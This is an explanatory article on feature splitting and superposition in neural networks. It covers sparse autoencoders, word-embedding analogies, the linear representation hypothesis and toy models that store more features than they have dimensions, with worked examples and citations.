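# Feature splitting and superposition: why one concept appears as several correlated features in a neural network

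## What it means for a network to split a concept

In the study of neural networks, feature splitting means finding several narrow features in place of one broad one. A researcher who looks inside a language model for a punctuation detector may instead find separate detectors for commas, full stops and question marks. Mathematics may similarly split into algebra and geometry, and words beginning with L into capitalized and uncapitalized ones. Some explanations concern the network itself, which may really store the three punctuation marks separately. Others concern the tool researchers use to read the network, usually a sparse autoencoder. They need such a tool largely because of superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

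### Activations, features and directions

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer represents the input as a list of numbers, called the activation vector, with one number for each neuron in the layer. A layer of 512 neurons produces a vector of 512 numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions. Language models split text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single marks such as a comma, and each token has its own activation vector at every layer.

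Here, a concept is a property of the input that a person can name, such as "is punctuation". A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not a person can name it. The distinction matters because a network's features may not match a person's concepts.

Researchers have not agreed on a stricter definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. They thought that counting any function of the input as a feature was too broad, since it would include mixtures such as "cat plus car" alongside cat and car. They thought that counting only properties people understand was too narrow, since a network that predicts how proteins fold may rely on a chemical structure that nobody has yet described. They used a third definition, which they admitted was slightly circular: a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large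 network would reliably devote a neuron. This does little to settle whether punctuation is one feature or several, since a large enough network might devote one neuron to punctuation in general and another to commas.

Most work on splitting assumes that a network writes each feature along a fixed direction in activation space, the feature direction. The activation vector h is then a sum:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

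Here n is the number of features, w₁ is the direction of feature 1, and f₁ is the value of that feature on the current input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, bases its definitions on this additive model. If a network has one feature for punctuation and another for commas, its activation vector on a comma contains w(punctuation) + w(comma), plus whatever else the network records about that token. Most features are zero on most tokens, a property called sparsity.

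The model is linear only in the step from feature values to the activation vector. Detecting a property in raw text can take any amount of nonlinear computation, as Elhage and colleagues point out. The next section gives the evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, which is the claim that real activations approximately follow the sum.

### Reading the network with a sparse autoencoder

In a trained network the activation vectors are visible, but the features and their directions are not. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to estimate them. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector h into a long list of numbers z, most of them zero:

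z = ReLU(Uh + b)

U is a matrix of learned weights, b is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from that list:

ĥ = a + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where a is another learned offset and d₁, d₂ and so on are learned directions, usually of length one. A latent is one unit of this machine. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define it as a pair: an activation zᵢ, which varies from input to input, and a decoder direction dᵢ, which does not. The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary, and their number is its width.

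Training pushes in two directions. The SAE should rebuild h accurately, and it should do so with few active latents. The usual way to combine the aims is to minimise

|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The squared term measures the reconstruction error, the sum in brackets penalizes activity, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. A common alternative drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of latents active on each input, choosing those with the strongest response.

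The decoder equation has the same form as the additive model, and the hope is that the directions dᵢ will be the directions wᵢ. Training does not guarantee this, because the objective includes only reconstruction and sparsity, not the network's features. Shi and colleagues therefore call the SAE's units "latents" and treat whether they are features as still to be established. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 account of deep learning theory, also cautions against assuming that an SAE shows "the" unique feature basis.

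Researchers choose how many latents a dictionary has, but they do not know how many features the network has, so they cannot count features by counting latents. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons in a small language model. If a narrow dictionary has one punctuation latent and a wide one has three, the wide dictionary may have separated three features that the narrow one combined, or it may have split one feature into three.

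### Four things that "spread out" can mean

Researchers use similar words for at least four different situations. The table shows how each would look for punctuation.

| Situation | What the network holds | What a researcher finds |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant copies | One punctuation feature, carried by several groups of neurons | Several detectors, each responding to every mark |
| Correlated sub-features | Separate features for the comma, full stop and question mark, with or without a general one | Several detectors, each responding to one mark |
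| One feature over many neurons | One punctuation feature, whose direction runs across many neurons | Many neurons that respond to every mark and to unrelated things as well |
| Several latents for one feature | One punctuation feature along one direction | Several latents, each responding to one mark |

Redundancy means that several neurons or directions carry the same information. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, found it in image classifiers. When the last hidden layer was wide enough, its neurons fell into groups that carried identical information and differed only by independent noise. In a network with 512 neurons in that layer, about 100 chosen at random were enough to classify almost all the training images correctly. A punctuation feature stored this way would survive the removal of most of its neurons.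 Its copies would also respond to the same tokens, unlike separate comma and full-stop detectors.

A network with correlated sub-features itself represents different punctuation marks separately. This helps a language model predict the next word, because a capital letter usually follows a full stop but less often follows a comma. The network may also have a general punctuation feature. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) define one feature as the parent of another if it is active whenever the other, its child, is active. "Comma" is then a child of "punctuation". A token cannot be both a comma and a full stop, so those two features are never active together, and the relevant correlation is between each of them and the parent.

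A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activation vectors, can make a network appear to have a general feature that it lacks. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, describes a code for coloured shapes in which every combination has its own neuron, such as one for red circles and another for red squares. A probe can predict "red" from this code by adding up the activations of the neurons for red shapes, but Olah argues that the code has no red feature. Similarly, a probe can detect punctuation in a network that has separate features for commas, full stops and question marks but no general punctuation feature. The probe's success shows that the layer contains the information, but not whether the network represents it as one feature.

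A feature can be spread over many neurons without being split, because its direction need not line up with any single neuron. For example, two neurons might represent two features with the directions w(punctuation) = (0.71, 0.71) and w(digit) = (0.71, −0.71). A comma gives the activation vector (0.71, 0.71), and a digit gives (0.71, −0.71). Each neuron's activation changes for both kinds of token, so someone who inspects the neurons one at a time sees two detectors that mix punctuation with digits. The two directions are still perpendicular. Multiplying the comma's vector by w(punctuation) entry by entry and adding the results gives 1, apart from rounding, and doing the same with w(digit) gives 0. Shi and colleagues use a rotation of this kind to show that neurons can be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties, without any superposition. Real neurons can respond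 to a much wider mix. Bricken and colleagues describe one that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, academic citations and English dialogue. Looking at directions instead of neurons removes the mixing caused by rotation but not the mixing caused by overlapping directions.

The remaining situation arises in the SAE, and Suvorikova and colleagues give an idealised model of it. In one dictionary, a single broad latent has activation z on every punctuation mark. In another, three narrow latents share that latent's decoder direction, one for commas, one for full stops and one for question marks. Each has the same activation z on its own marks and zero elsewhere. The two dictionaries reconstruct every activation vector equally well, and each has exactly one active latent on every mark, so in this ideal case neither the reconstruction error nor the sparsity penalty favours the single latent over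 the three narrow ones.

In the same model, how similar two latents appear depends on whether their directions or their activations are compared. Suppose that commas account for half of the broad latent's total squared activation, full stops for 40 per cent and question marks for 10 per cent. The similarity in activation between the broad latent and each fragment is the square root of the fragment's share, or about 0.71, 0.63 and 0.32. The similarity in direction is 1 for all three. The question-mark latent therefore looks identical to the punctuation latent in direction but only weakly similar in activation.

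### When the situations mix

Trained dictionaries are seldom this tidy. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), the source of the punctuation example, describes a mixture of two of the situations. The network has a general punctuation feature as well as the specific ones, but the SAE has no latent for the general feature. Each specific latent includes the missing direction, so the comma latent points along w(punctuation) + w(comma) and the full-stop latent along w(punctuation) + w(full stop). This shared part makes the two latents look related. If the underlying directions are perpendicular and of equal length, the latents' cosine similarity is 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

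One could also treat the sum w(punctuation) + w(comma) as a single feature direction, and do the same for the other two marks. The network would then have three features with overlapping directions and no punctuation feature. As long as punctuation never occurs without one of the three marks, both descriptions fit the activation vectors exactly, so even a better SAE could not settle which is right. Choosing between them takes other evidence, such as how later layers use the shared part.

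Published examples of splitting often don't establish whether the network itself has one feature or several. Chanin and colleagues examined a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for the first layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and found two latents that matched a probe for words beginning with L, one for tokens with a lower-case l and the other for tokens with a capital L. They did not consider such a split necessarily a problem, since both halves are easy to recognise and a user may want either two separate latents or a single combined one. Their finding is consistent with the model having either one "starts with L" feature or two. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes a family of punctuation latents, including one for sentence endings marked by full stops or ellipses, one for a wider range of sentence boundaries and one for dashes and list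 markers. These latents are grouped because their verbal explanations are similar, which is only indirect evidence about the network.

The question of whether a concept is one feature or three may not always have an answer. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they thought the recurrence of similar features in different models supported the first view. If features were only a description, the question would be which description is more useful. It becomes a question about the network once the two answers lead to different predictions, for example about the effect of deleting one direction.

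### Spare parameters and scarce dimensions

The same network can have redundant copies of a concept, which suggest it has spare room, and superposition, which suggests it has too little. This is possible because the two claims are based on comparing different quantities.

An overparameterised network has more parameters (adjustable weights) than it needs to fit its training data. It can still have more features than dimensions in a given layer, because the number of dimensions depends on the layer's width. A layer of 200 neurons has room for only 200 mutually perpendicular directions, however many weights lead into it.

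Suppose a classifier has four layers of 200 neurons each and is trained on 5,000 labelled sentences. There are 200 × 200 = 40,000 weights between each pair of neighbouring layers, or 120,000 in all, so the network could probably fit every label. But the sentences may have thousands of properties worth recording, and each layer has only 200 dimensions to record them in. Doubling the width of every layer would double the dimensions but quadruple the weights, so the number of parameters grows faster than the number of dimensions as the network widens.

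Two real layers of the same width lie far apart on this scale. Doimo and colleagues' image classifier, where they found that 100 neurons were enough, had 512 in its last hidden layer and fitted its training data with almost no errors. They estimated that the activation vectors in that layer varied along only about 12 independent dimensions, so it had space for many copies. The language-model layer that Bricken and colleagues studied also had 512 neurons, but the model had trained on 100 billion tokens of varied text, and their main analysis covered a dictionary of 4,096 latents, most of which they judged interpretable. If even a fair share of those latents correspond to features, that layer was short of dimensions. Redundancy is therefore a likely explanation in the image classifier and a weaker one in the language model. The following sections examine the evidence for each of the four situations,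 mechanism by mechanism.

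## What vector arithmetic shows about linear directions

The best-known evidence that concepts correspond to directions comes from word embeddings, the vectors a model learns for the words in its vocabulary. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013), Mikolov, Yih and Zweig reported that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The additive model predicts this result if "royal", "male" and "female" each have a direction.

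### The procedure and its scores

An analogy question, such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", gives three words and leaves out the fourth. To answer it, a program subtracts the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" and adds the difference, called the offset, to the vector for "king". The result almost never matches a word's vector exactly, so the program picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to it. The answer counts as correct only if that word is "queen".

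Mikolov, Yih and Zweig used vectors from a language model trained on 320 million words of broadcast news. With 640-dimensional vectors, they correctly answered 34.7 per cent of a set of grammatical questions, compared with 11.3 per cent using latent semantic analysis, an older statistical method, on the same text. Guessing would have scored a small fraction of one per cent. Their largest vectors, which combined several models, scored 39.6 per cent overall and 62.2 per cent on verbs.

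In the same year, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the simpler models now known as word2vec and a larger test. The test has 8,869 semantic questions, such as Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to Norway, and 10,675 syntactic ones, such as great is to greater as tough is to tougher. The best model, trained to predict the words around each word in 6 billion words of news, answered 65.6 per cent of the questions correctly. The offset from copper to Cu correctly led from zinc to Zn and from gold to Au, but wrongly led from uranium to plutonium. Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using just one, raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

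### Why a sum of directions predicts parallelograms

Suppose that each word's vector is the sum of the directions for its attributes, so that man = male, woman = female, king = royal + male and queen = royal + female. Then

king − man + woman = (royal + male) − male + female = royal + female = queen

The four words form a parallelogram because going from man to woman and from king to queen makes the same change, replacing male with female and changing nothing else. Real words also have meanings of their own. If queen = royal + female + e, where e stands for whatever is peculiar to the word "queen", such as the chess piece, then king − man + woman misses queen by exactly e. It still gives the right answer if queen is the closest word to the result.

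Some ways of storing the same information fail this test. Olah describes a code for coloured shapes in which each combination has its own neuron, so the vectors for red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square are all perpendicular. In this code, red circle − red square + blue square has a cosine similarity of zero with blue circle. A probe for "red" would still succeed, so a successful probe is weaker evidence than a successful analogy that a network builds its representation of a red circle from reusable parts.

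A successful analogy can't show how many features are involved. The sum above comes out the same whether male and female are two separate directions or opposite signs of a single gender direction. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) raise a similar doubt in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, asking whether the difference between man and woman represents femaleness, maleness or a change from one to the other.

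### Where the parallelograms come from

Word2vec's training objective does not mention analogies. Training only adjusts the vectors so that they predict which words occur near one another, so the regularity must come from the text. Most explanations start from a result of Levy and Goldberg (2014), which *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) also takes as a foundation. They connected word2vec to the factorisation of a table of pointwise mutual information (PMI). The entry for words i and j is

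PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

where P(i, j) is the probability of finding the two words near each other and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. The entry is zero if the words occur together only as often as chance would predict. Factorising the table means finding a short vector for each word and for each context word, so that their dot products approximate the entries.

The logarithm turns multiplied probabilities into sums. Suppose being royal makes a word eight times as likely to occur near "tiara", and being female makes it four times as likely, whatever its other attributes. If "man" occurs near "tiara" at a quarter of the chance rate, then "woman" occurs there at the chance rate, "king" at twice that rate and "queen" at eight times. The logarithms to base 2 are −2, 0, 1 and 3. King − man + woman gives 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, the value for queen. Without the logarithm,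 the same calculation gives 2 − 0.25 + 1 = 2.75, while the value for queen is 8. If attributes multiply in this way for every context word, the rows of the PMI table form parallelograms, and vectors that reproduce the table accurately will form them too.

Several theories make this argument precise. Arora and colleagues (2016) derived the link between dot products and PMI from a model in which a slowly drifting topic determines which words are likely at each point in a text. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) gives conditions on the co-occurrence statistics under which an analogy holds exactly, without assuming a drifting topic. *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) uses the idea of paraphrase. If "king" and "woman" together predict nearly the same surrounding words as "queen" and "man" together, the vectors approximately satisfy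 the analogy, and explicit error terms account for the remaining differences.

In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) list four observations that an explanation of linear analogies should reproduce. The analogy structure already appears in the leading eigenvectors of the co-occurrence table, the directions that account for most of its variation. It strengthens as more eigenvectors are included, then levels off. It is clearer when one takes the logarithm of the table's entries. It also persists after researchers remove from the corpus all the word pairs involved in the relation, such as king with queen and man with woman, which rules out the idea that a model simply learns which partners occur together. Korchinski and colleagues reproduce all four observations in a model where words have binary attributes that determine their co-occurrence.

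Karkada and colleagues (2025) analysed how the vectors develop during training in models similar to word2vec. With a simplified objective, the model learns the main directions of the co-occurrence statistics one at a time, strongest first. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* likewise treats concepts as principal components of the training data's statistics. Broad distinctions probably account for more variation than fine ones, in which case such a model would learn a general direction before the specific ones. But these theories concern simple models, and a deep language model could combine the same statistics differently.

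### What the analogy scores measured

Mikolov and colleagues discarded the question's own words before choosing the word closest to king − man + woman, a step they mention in passing and popular accounts usually omit. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, allowed those words as answers and found that the procedure returned the start word in 93 per cent of cases. For example, if asked to complete "debug is to debugging as scream is to", it would typically answer "scream". In another 5 per cent of cases, it returned the second word of the example pair, which here is "debugging".

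Excluding the question's own words from the possible answers can also mislead people about what a model has learned. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) tested a widely used set of word2vec vectors and found that accuracy on the Google questions fell from 0.74 to 0.21 without this exclusion. They also tested analogies that other researchers had cited as evidence of gender bias. For "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", the standard procedure returned "gynecologist" because it could not return "doctor", the unbiased answer. Without the exclusion, it returned "doctor". Nissim and colleagues do not deny that embeddings contain human biases, but they argue that this procedure is not a good way to show them.

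Excluding the question's words creates a second problem, because the right answer is often the start word's nearest remaining neighbour. When Linzen ignored the example pair and returned that neighbour, the answer was right for 70 per cent of plurals. Even subtracting the offset instead of adding it worked for 45 per cent of them. Over the whole test, the ordinary method scored 0.60 and the nearest neighbour 0.24, so the offset did help, but how much it helped varied widely between relations. Reversing the questions also changed the results, although both directions used the same offset. Accuracy on American cities and their states fell from 0.69 to 0.17, perhaps because many cities map to one state.

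Rogers and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the right answer got farther from the start word. The answer also depended heavily on the choice of example pair. When they tried to get from "marry" to "remarry" using ten different pairs, such as tell and retell or discover and rediscover, only apply and reapply gave "remarry". The others gave words such as "fiancée", "eloped" and "marries". If "again" is a direction in these vectors, the offset of a single pair is a poor estimate of it.

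### What survives the objections

A failed analogy does not show that the offsets have nothing in common. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, separated the test's faults from the question it was meant to answer. Let b be the start word, b* the right answer, o the offset of the example pair and o* the offset from b to b*. For word vectors of length one, their algebra implies that the right answer beats the start word only if

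o · o* > 1 − cos(b, b*)

Two unit vectors with cosine c are √(2(1 − c)) apart. If the two offsets are equally long, the condition therefore reduces to cos(o, o*) > 0.5 for any c. The offsets must then lie within 60 degrees of each other, which is a demanding standard in 300 dimensions, where unrelated directions are almost perpendicular.

Real offsets for the same relation are usually not parallel. For grammatical inflections, such as singular and plural, the average cosine between them was 0.295. Each offset can be treated as a shared component plus a remainder specific to the word pair. If the remainders are perpendicular to one another and to the shared component, a cosine of 0.295 means that the shared component accounts for about 30 per cent of the squared length. A single offset then has a cosine of 0.54 with the shared direction, but the average of ten has a cosine of 0.90 because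 the remainders partly cancel. This may be why averaging ten example pairs helped Mikolov and colleagues.

Some of the shared part may have nothing to do with correct pairing. Countries occupy one region of the space and capitals another, so the offset from France to Beijing points in roughly the same direction as the one from China to Paris. Fournier and colleagues therefore compared true pairs with shuffled ones. Their pairing consistency score is the chance that two true offsets are more parallel than two shuffled offsets, with 0.5 meaning no difference. They tested 40 relations of four types:

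| Type of relation | Example | Average cosine, true pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | student, students | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivational | home, homeless | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | Greece, Athens | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic | sofa, couch | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

The evidence for a common direction is strong for inflections, moderate for derived words and weak for the other two types. The famous country and capital analogies are in the encyclopedic group, where most of the parallelism remains after shuffling. Other embeddings scored higher on some relations, up to 0.924 on inflections for one that also used a database of word meanings.

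A concept can also be linear in a weaker sense. A flat boundary may separate words for women from words for men even if the offset differs from pair to pair. *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes* (2020) builds a method on this assumption alone. Rogers and colleagues tested a related method, LRCos, which trains a classifier for the target class and then chooses a word that belongs to the class and lies close to the start word. LRCos was much more accurate than adding an offset, and allowing the question's own words as answers did not lower its accuracy. A linear classifier can therefore often detect a concept in word vectors even where adding a fixed vector does not reliably change it.

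### Vector arithmetic inside language models

A word embedding has one vector per word, but a language model computes a new vector for each token at every layer. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for offsets in this computation. They gave models a few examples of a task, such as naming the capital of a country, and tracked the activation vector across layers. In the middle layers it pointed towards the country, say Poland. A later feed-forward layer, which transforms each token's vector separately, added a vector that moved the activation towards Warsaw. When the researchers added the same vector in an unrelated context that mentioned China, the model's output shifted towards Beijing.

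This is stronger evidence than an analogy score because it involves an intervention. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by the evidence they need, and they place a successful probe near the bottom and an edit that changes the model's behaviour much nearer the top. Merullo and colleagues found the mechanism in models of very different sizes, in tasks involving capital cities, capital letters and past tenses. They did not find it in tasks where the model could copy the answer from the prompt, so it is one of several ways a language model can relate two words.

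Other information in the same vector can hide an offset. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) studied Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. Some of its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, copy the meaning of words, and others copy their literal form. They used the weights of the meaning-copying heads to extract part of each activation vector and did the arithmetic on that part. Accuracy on analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing rose from 47 per cent on the whole vectors to 80 per cent. The weights of the form-copying heads gave a part suited to changes of form, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Some analogies that fail on whole vectors may therefore fail because unrelated features interfere.

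### Which angles matter

Arguments about shared directions rely on the angles between a language model's vectors, but the model's predictions do not determine those angles. To score each possible next word, the model takes the dot product of its final activation vector with an output vector for that word. If all the activation vectors were stretched along some direction and the output vectors were shrunk along the same direction by the same factor, every prediction would stay the same, but the angles would change.

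Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed a way to choose among these equivalent geometries. Their causal inner product should make two concepts perpendicular if one can vary freely without the other, as the language of a word and its gender can. Under further assumptions they estimate it by

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀC⁻¹y

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which records how their coordinates vary together over the vocabulary. Suppose that each output vector is a random multiple of (1, 0) plus an independent random multiple of (1, 1), both multiples having a variance of one. The two directions are 45 degrees apart by ordinary measurement. But C then has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), its inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and the causal inner product of the two directions is exactly zero. In Llama-2,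 Park and colleagues found that most pairs of unrelated concepts came out close to perpendicular under this measure.

This matters for splitting because the cosine similarity between two latents depends partly on the coordinates. A similarity of 0.5 could reflect a shared parent or an uneven spread of vectors in that part of the space. Comparing the same latents under both inner products would help distinguish these explanations, at least near the output, where the argument for the causal inner product applies most directly.

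### The weak and strong forms of the hypothesis

The weak form of the linear representation hypothesis is that some concepts correspond to directions in a network's activation space. The results for inflections and Merullo and colleagues' interventions support this well. The strong form is that every feature has a single direction, and that activations are sums of such features and little else. Successful analogies cannot establish the strong form, however many there are, because researchers choose which relations to test and tend to choose ones they can name.

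Failed analogies are not clear evidence against the strong form either. Car and automobile are synonyms, and so are snake and serpent, but there is no reason to expect the same attribute to change in both pairs. The near-chance score for lexicographic relations may be due more to the relations than to the vectors. A feature that needs more than one dimension would be a better counterexample. One candidate, discussed in a later section, is days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

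A sparse autoencoder (SAE) relies on something close to the strong form, because its decoder can only add up fixed directions. If a network represents a concept in some other way, the SAE still has to approximate it with directions and may need several latents to do so.

### Related directions without splitting

The same arithmetic offers an innocent explanation for families of similar directions. A specific concept can be a shared parent direction plus an offset of its own, as in the sum w(punctuation) + w(comma). If the parent has length p and the offsets have length q and are perpendicular to it and to one another, the cosine similarity between the sums for any two marks is

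p² / (p² + q²)

Suppose the direction for each punctuation mark is the sum of a shared parent and an offset specific to that mark, with the offsets equally long and perpendicular to the parent and to each other. The cosine similarity between two of these sums is 0.8 if the parent is twice as long as the offsets and 0.2 if it is half as long. Three directions with a similarity of 0.8 may therefore mean that the network kept one punctuation feature whole and added a different detail for each mark, rather than that the feature was split. Subtracting one sum from another cancels the parent, just as woman − man cancels whatever the two words share. Averaging the sums keeps the parent and shrinks the offsets, which some methods for merging latents make use of.

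In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe, Jiang and Veitch (2024) predicted that the vector for a general concept, such as "animal", is perpendicular, under the causal inner product, to the difference between that vector and the vector for a more specific concept in the same hierarchy, such as "mammal". Intuitively, going from animal to mammal should add detail without changing how strongly the vector indicates an animal. They estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and found the predicted pattern in the language models Gemma and LLaMA-3.

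Perpendicularity alone is weak evidence for a real parent, though. Suppose n unrelated words have mutually perpendicular vectors of length one, and we call their average the parent. The average has a squared length of 1/n, and its dot product with each word is also 1/n. The difference between each word and the average is therefore exactly perpendicular to the average, even though the group is arbitrary. A better test is to average some members of a group and take the dot product of that average with each member left out. For the unrelated words the result is zero, but a real parent direction would also appear in the members left out.

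Finding a parent and its offsets also does not show that the network uses superposition. Shi and colleagues say a network uses superposition only if its feature directions overlap and a single decoder can recover the value of each feature to a stated accuracy. Four dimensions have room for perpendicular directions for punctuation, comma, full stop and question mark. The vectors for the three marks overlap only because each includes the parent. Similarly, word2vec can give vectors to a million words in a few hundred dimensions without storing a million features, since the words may be combinations of far fewer attributes. Showing superposition requires evidence that the attributes outnumber the dimensions.

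## How a layer stores more features than it has dimensions

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give an exact form of the two conditions for superposition, overlapping directions and recoverable values. The direction of each feature in a set must have a nonzero dot product with the direction of at least one other. In addition, a single decoder must recover every feature in the set to a chosen accuracy, measured by

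R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the feature)

A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means that the decoder does no better than always guessing the feature's average.

The overlap condition excludes rotated codes, such as the earlier one for punctuation and digits. The recovery condition excludes directions packed so tightly that no decoder can tell the features apart. Neither condition requires more features than dimensions, since directions that share a parent overlap even in a layer with enough dimensions for every feature. Shi and colleagues therefore also count the features that meet both conditions and divide by the number of dimensions. Only a result above 1 means the layer holds more features than dimensions.

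### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example has two features and a single neuron. Each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The neuron's activation is

h = f₁ − f₂

The two directions are +1 and −1, so they overlap completely. A decoder can nevertheless read the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h):

| f₁ | f₂ | h | Reading of f₁ | Reading of f₂ | Probability |
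|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (1 − p)² |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | p(1 − p) |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | p(1 − p) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | p² |

The readings are wrong only in the last row, where the two features cancel. The mean squared error for each feature is therefore p². Its variance is p(1 − p), which gives

R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p / (1 − p)

If each feature is active on 10 per cent of inputs, R² is 0.89. At 1 per cent it is 0.99.

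A linear decoder does much worse. Its best estimate of the first feature is p + h/2. When only the second feature is active, the estimate is p − 1/2, although the correct value is 0. Shi and colleagues show that R² is exactly 1/2 however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a feature that a nonlinear decoder recovers almost perfectly.

Sharing the neuron reduces error only if the features are sparse. If the neuron stores only the first feature and the decoder always outputs 0 for the second, the expected squared error is p. Sharing has a total expected error of 2p², which is smaller when p is below 1/2. If the decoder instead outputs the second feature's average, sharing has the smaller error only when p is below 1/3.

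### Three features in a plane

Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart, which makes each pair's dot product −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with value t, the dot products of the activation vector with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so recovery is exact. If the first two features are both active with value t, the dot products are t/2, t/2 and −t, so the ReLU keeps the right features but at half their values. If all three are active with the same value, the directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, just as it is when nothing is active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

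Commas, full stops and question marks would suit this arrangement, since a token cannot be two marks at once. The layer would detect each mark accurately, but it would have no linear direction for punctuation in general. A probe for punctuation would need the same positive dot product with all three directions. The directions add up to zero, so the three dot products must too, which is impossible if all three are positive.

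Some overlap is unavoidable whenever features outnumber dimensions. For n directions of length one in m dimensions, the squared dot products between different directions add up to at least

n(n − m) / m

counting each pair twice. To see why, put all the dot products in a table with n rows and n columns. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to n. At most m of them can be nonzero, because the directions occupy only m dimensions. The squares of m numbers that add up to n must total at least n²/m, and the squared eigenvalues have the same total as the squared entries of the table. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal gives the bound. Three directions at 120 degrees meet it exactly, since both sides equal 1.5.

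In a wide layer, the unavoidable overlap between any two features can be small. For 4,096 unit-length features in 512 dimensions, the squared dot products between distinct features must sum to at least 28,672. Spread over almost 17 million ordered pairs, that minimum gives a typical dot product of about 0.04, or an angle of about 88 degrees. Reading one feature therefore picks up only a little from each of the others, although these amounts can add up when many features are active.

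### What small networks learn

These examples show that a layer can store extra features, but not that training will produce such a code. Elhage and colleagues tested this with networks small enough to inspect completely. Each input x was a list of n artificial features. A feature was zero with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list to m numbers and rebuilt it with the same weights:

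h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i, and b is a learned offset. Training minimised the average of

I₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + I₂(x₂ − x′₂)² + … + Iₙ(xₙ − x′ₙ)²

where the importance Iᵢ determines how much errors on feature i count.

With 20 features and five dimensions, the network stored only the five most important features, along perpendicular directions, when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, first as pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in more complicated arrangements. A network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. The ReLU allows a network to store more because it removes negative interference. A negative offset also removes small positive interference, but it slightly reduces the true values.

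Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension. They varied how often the features were active and made the second feature anywhere from a tenth as important as the first to ten times as important. Depending on these two settings, the second feature was absent, stored in superposition or given the dimension to itself, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. They call the map of these outcomes a phase diagram, by analogy with the boundaries between ice, water and steam.

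The on-off features of the earlier example give a rough idea of its shape. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, the loss is Ip when only the first is stored, p when only the second is stored, and (1 + I)p² when they share a dimension. If the two are equally important, sharing gives the lowest loss when p is below 1/2. If one is ten times as important as the other, p must be below about 0.09. Superposition is therefore most likely for rare features of similar importance, and a much more important feature tends to get its own dimension.

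The map shows what training produced, which may not be the best possible encoding. Shi and colleagues also point to a calculation by Tom McGrath for a version of the network without the offset. In that version, when both features are important and often active, the best solution can give them nearly the same positive weight. A network can therefore blend two unrelated features because it has too few dimensions to keep them separate.

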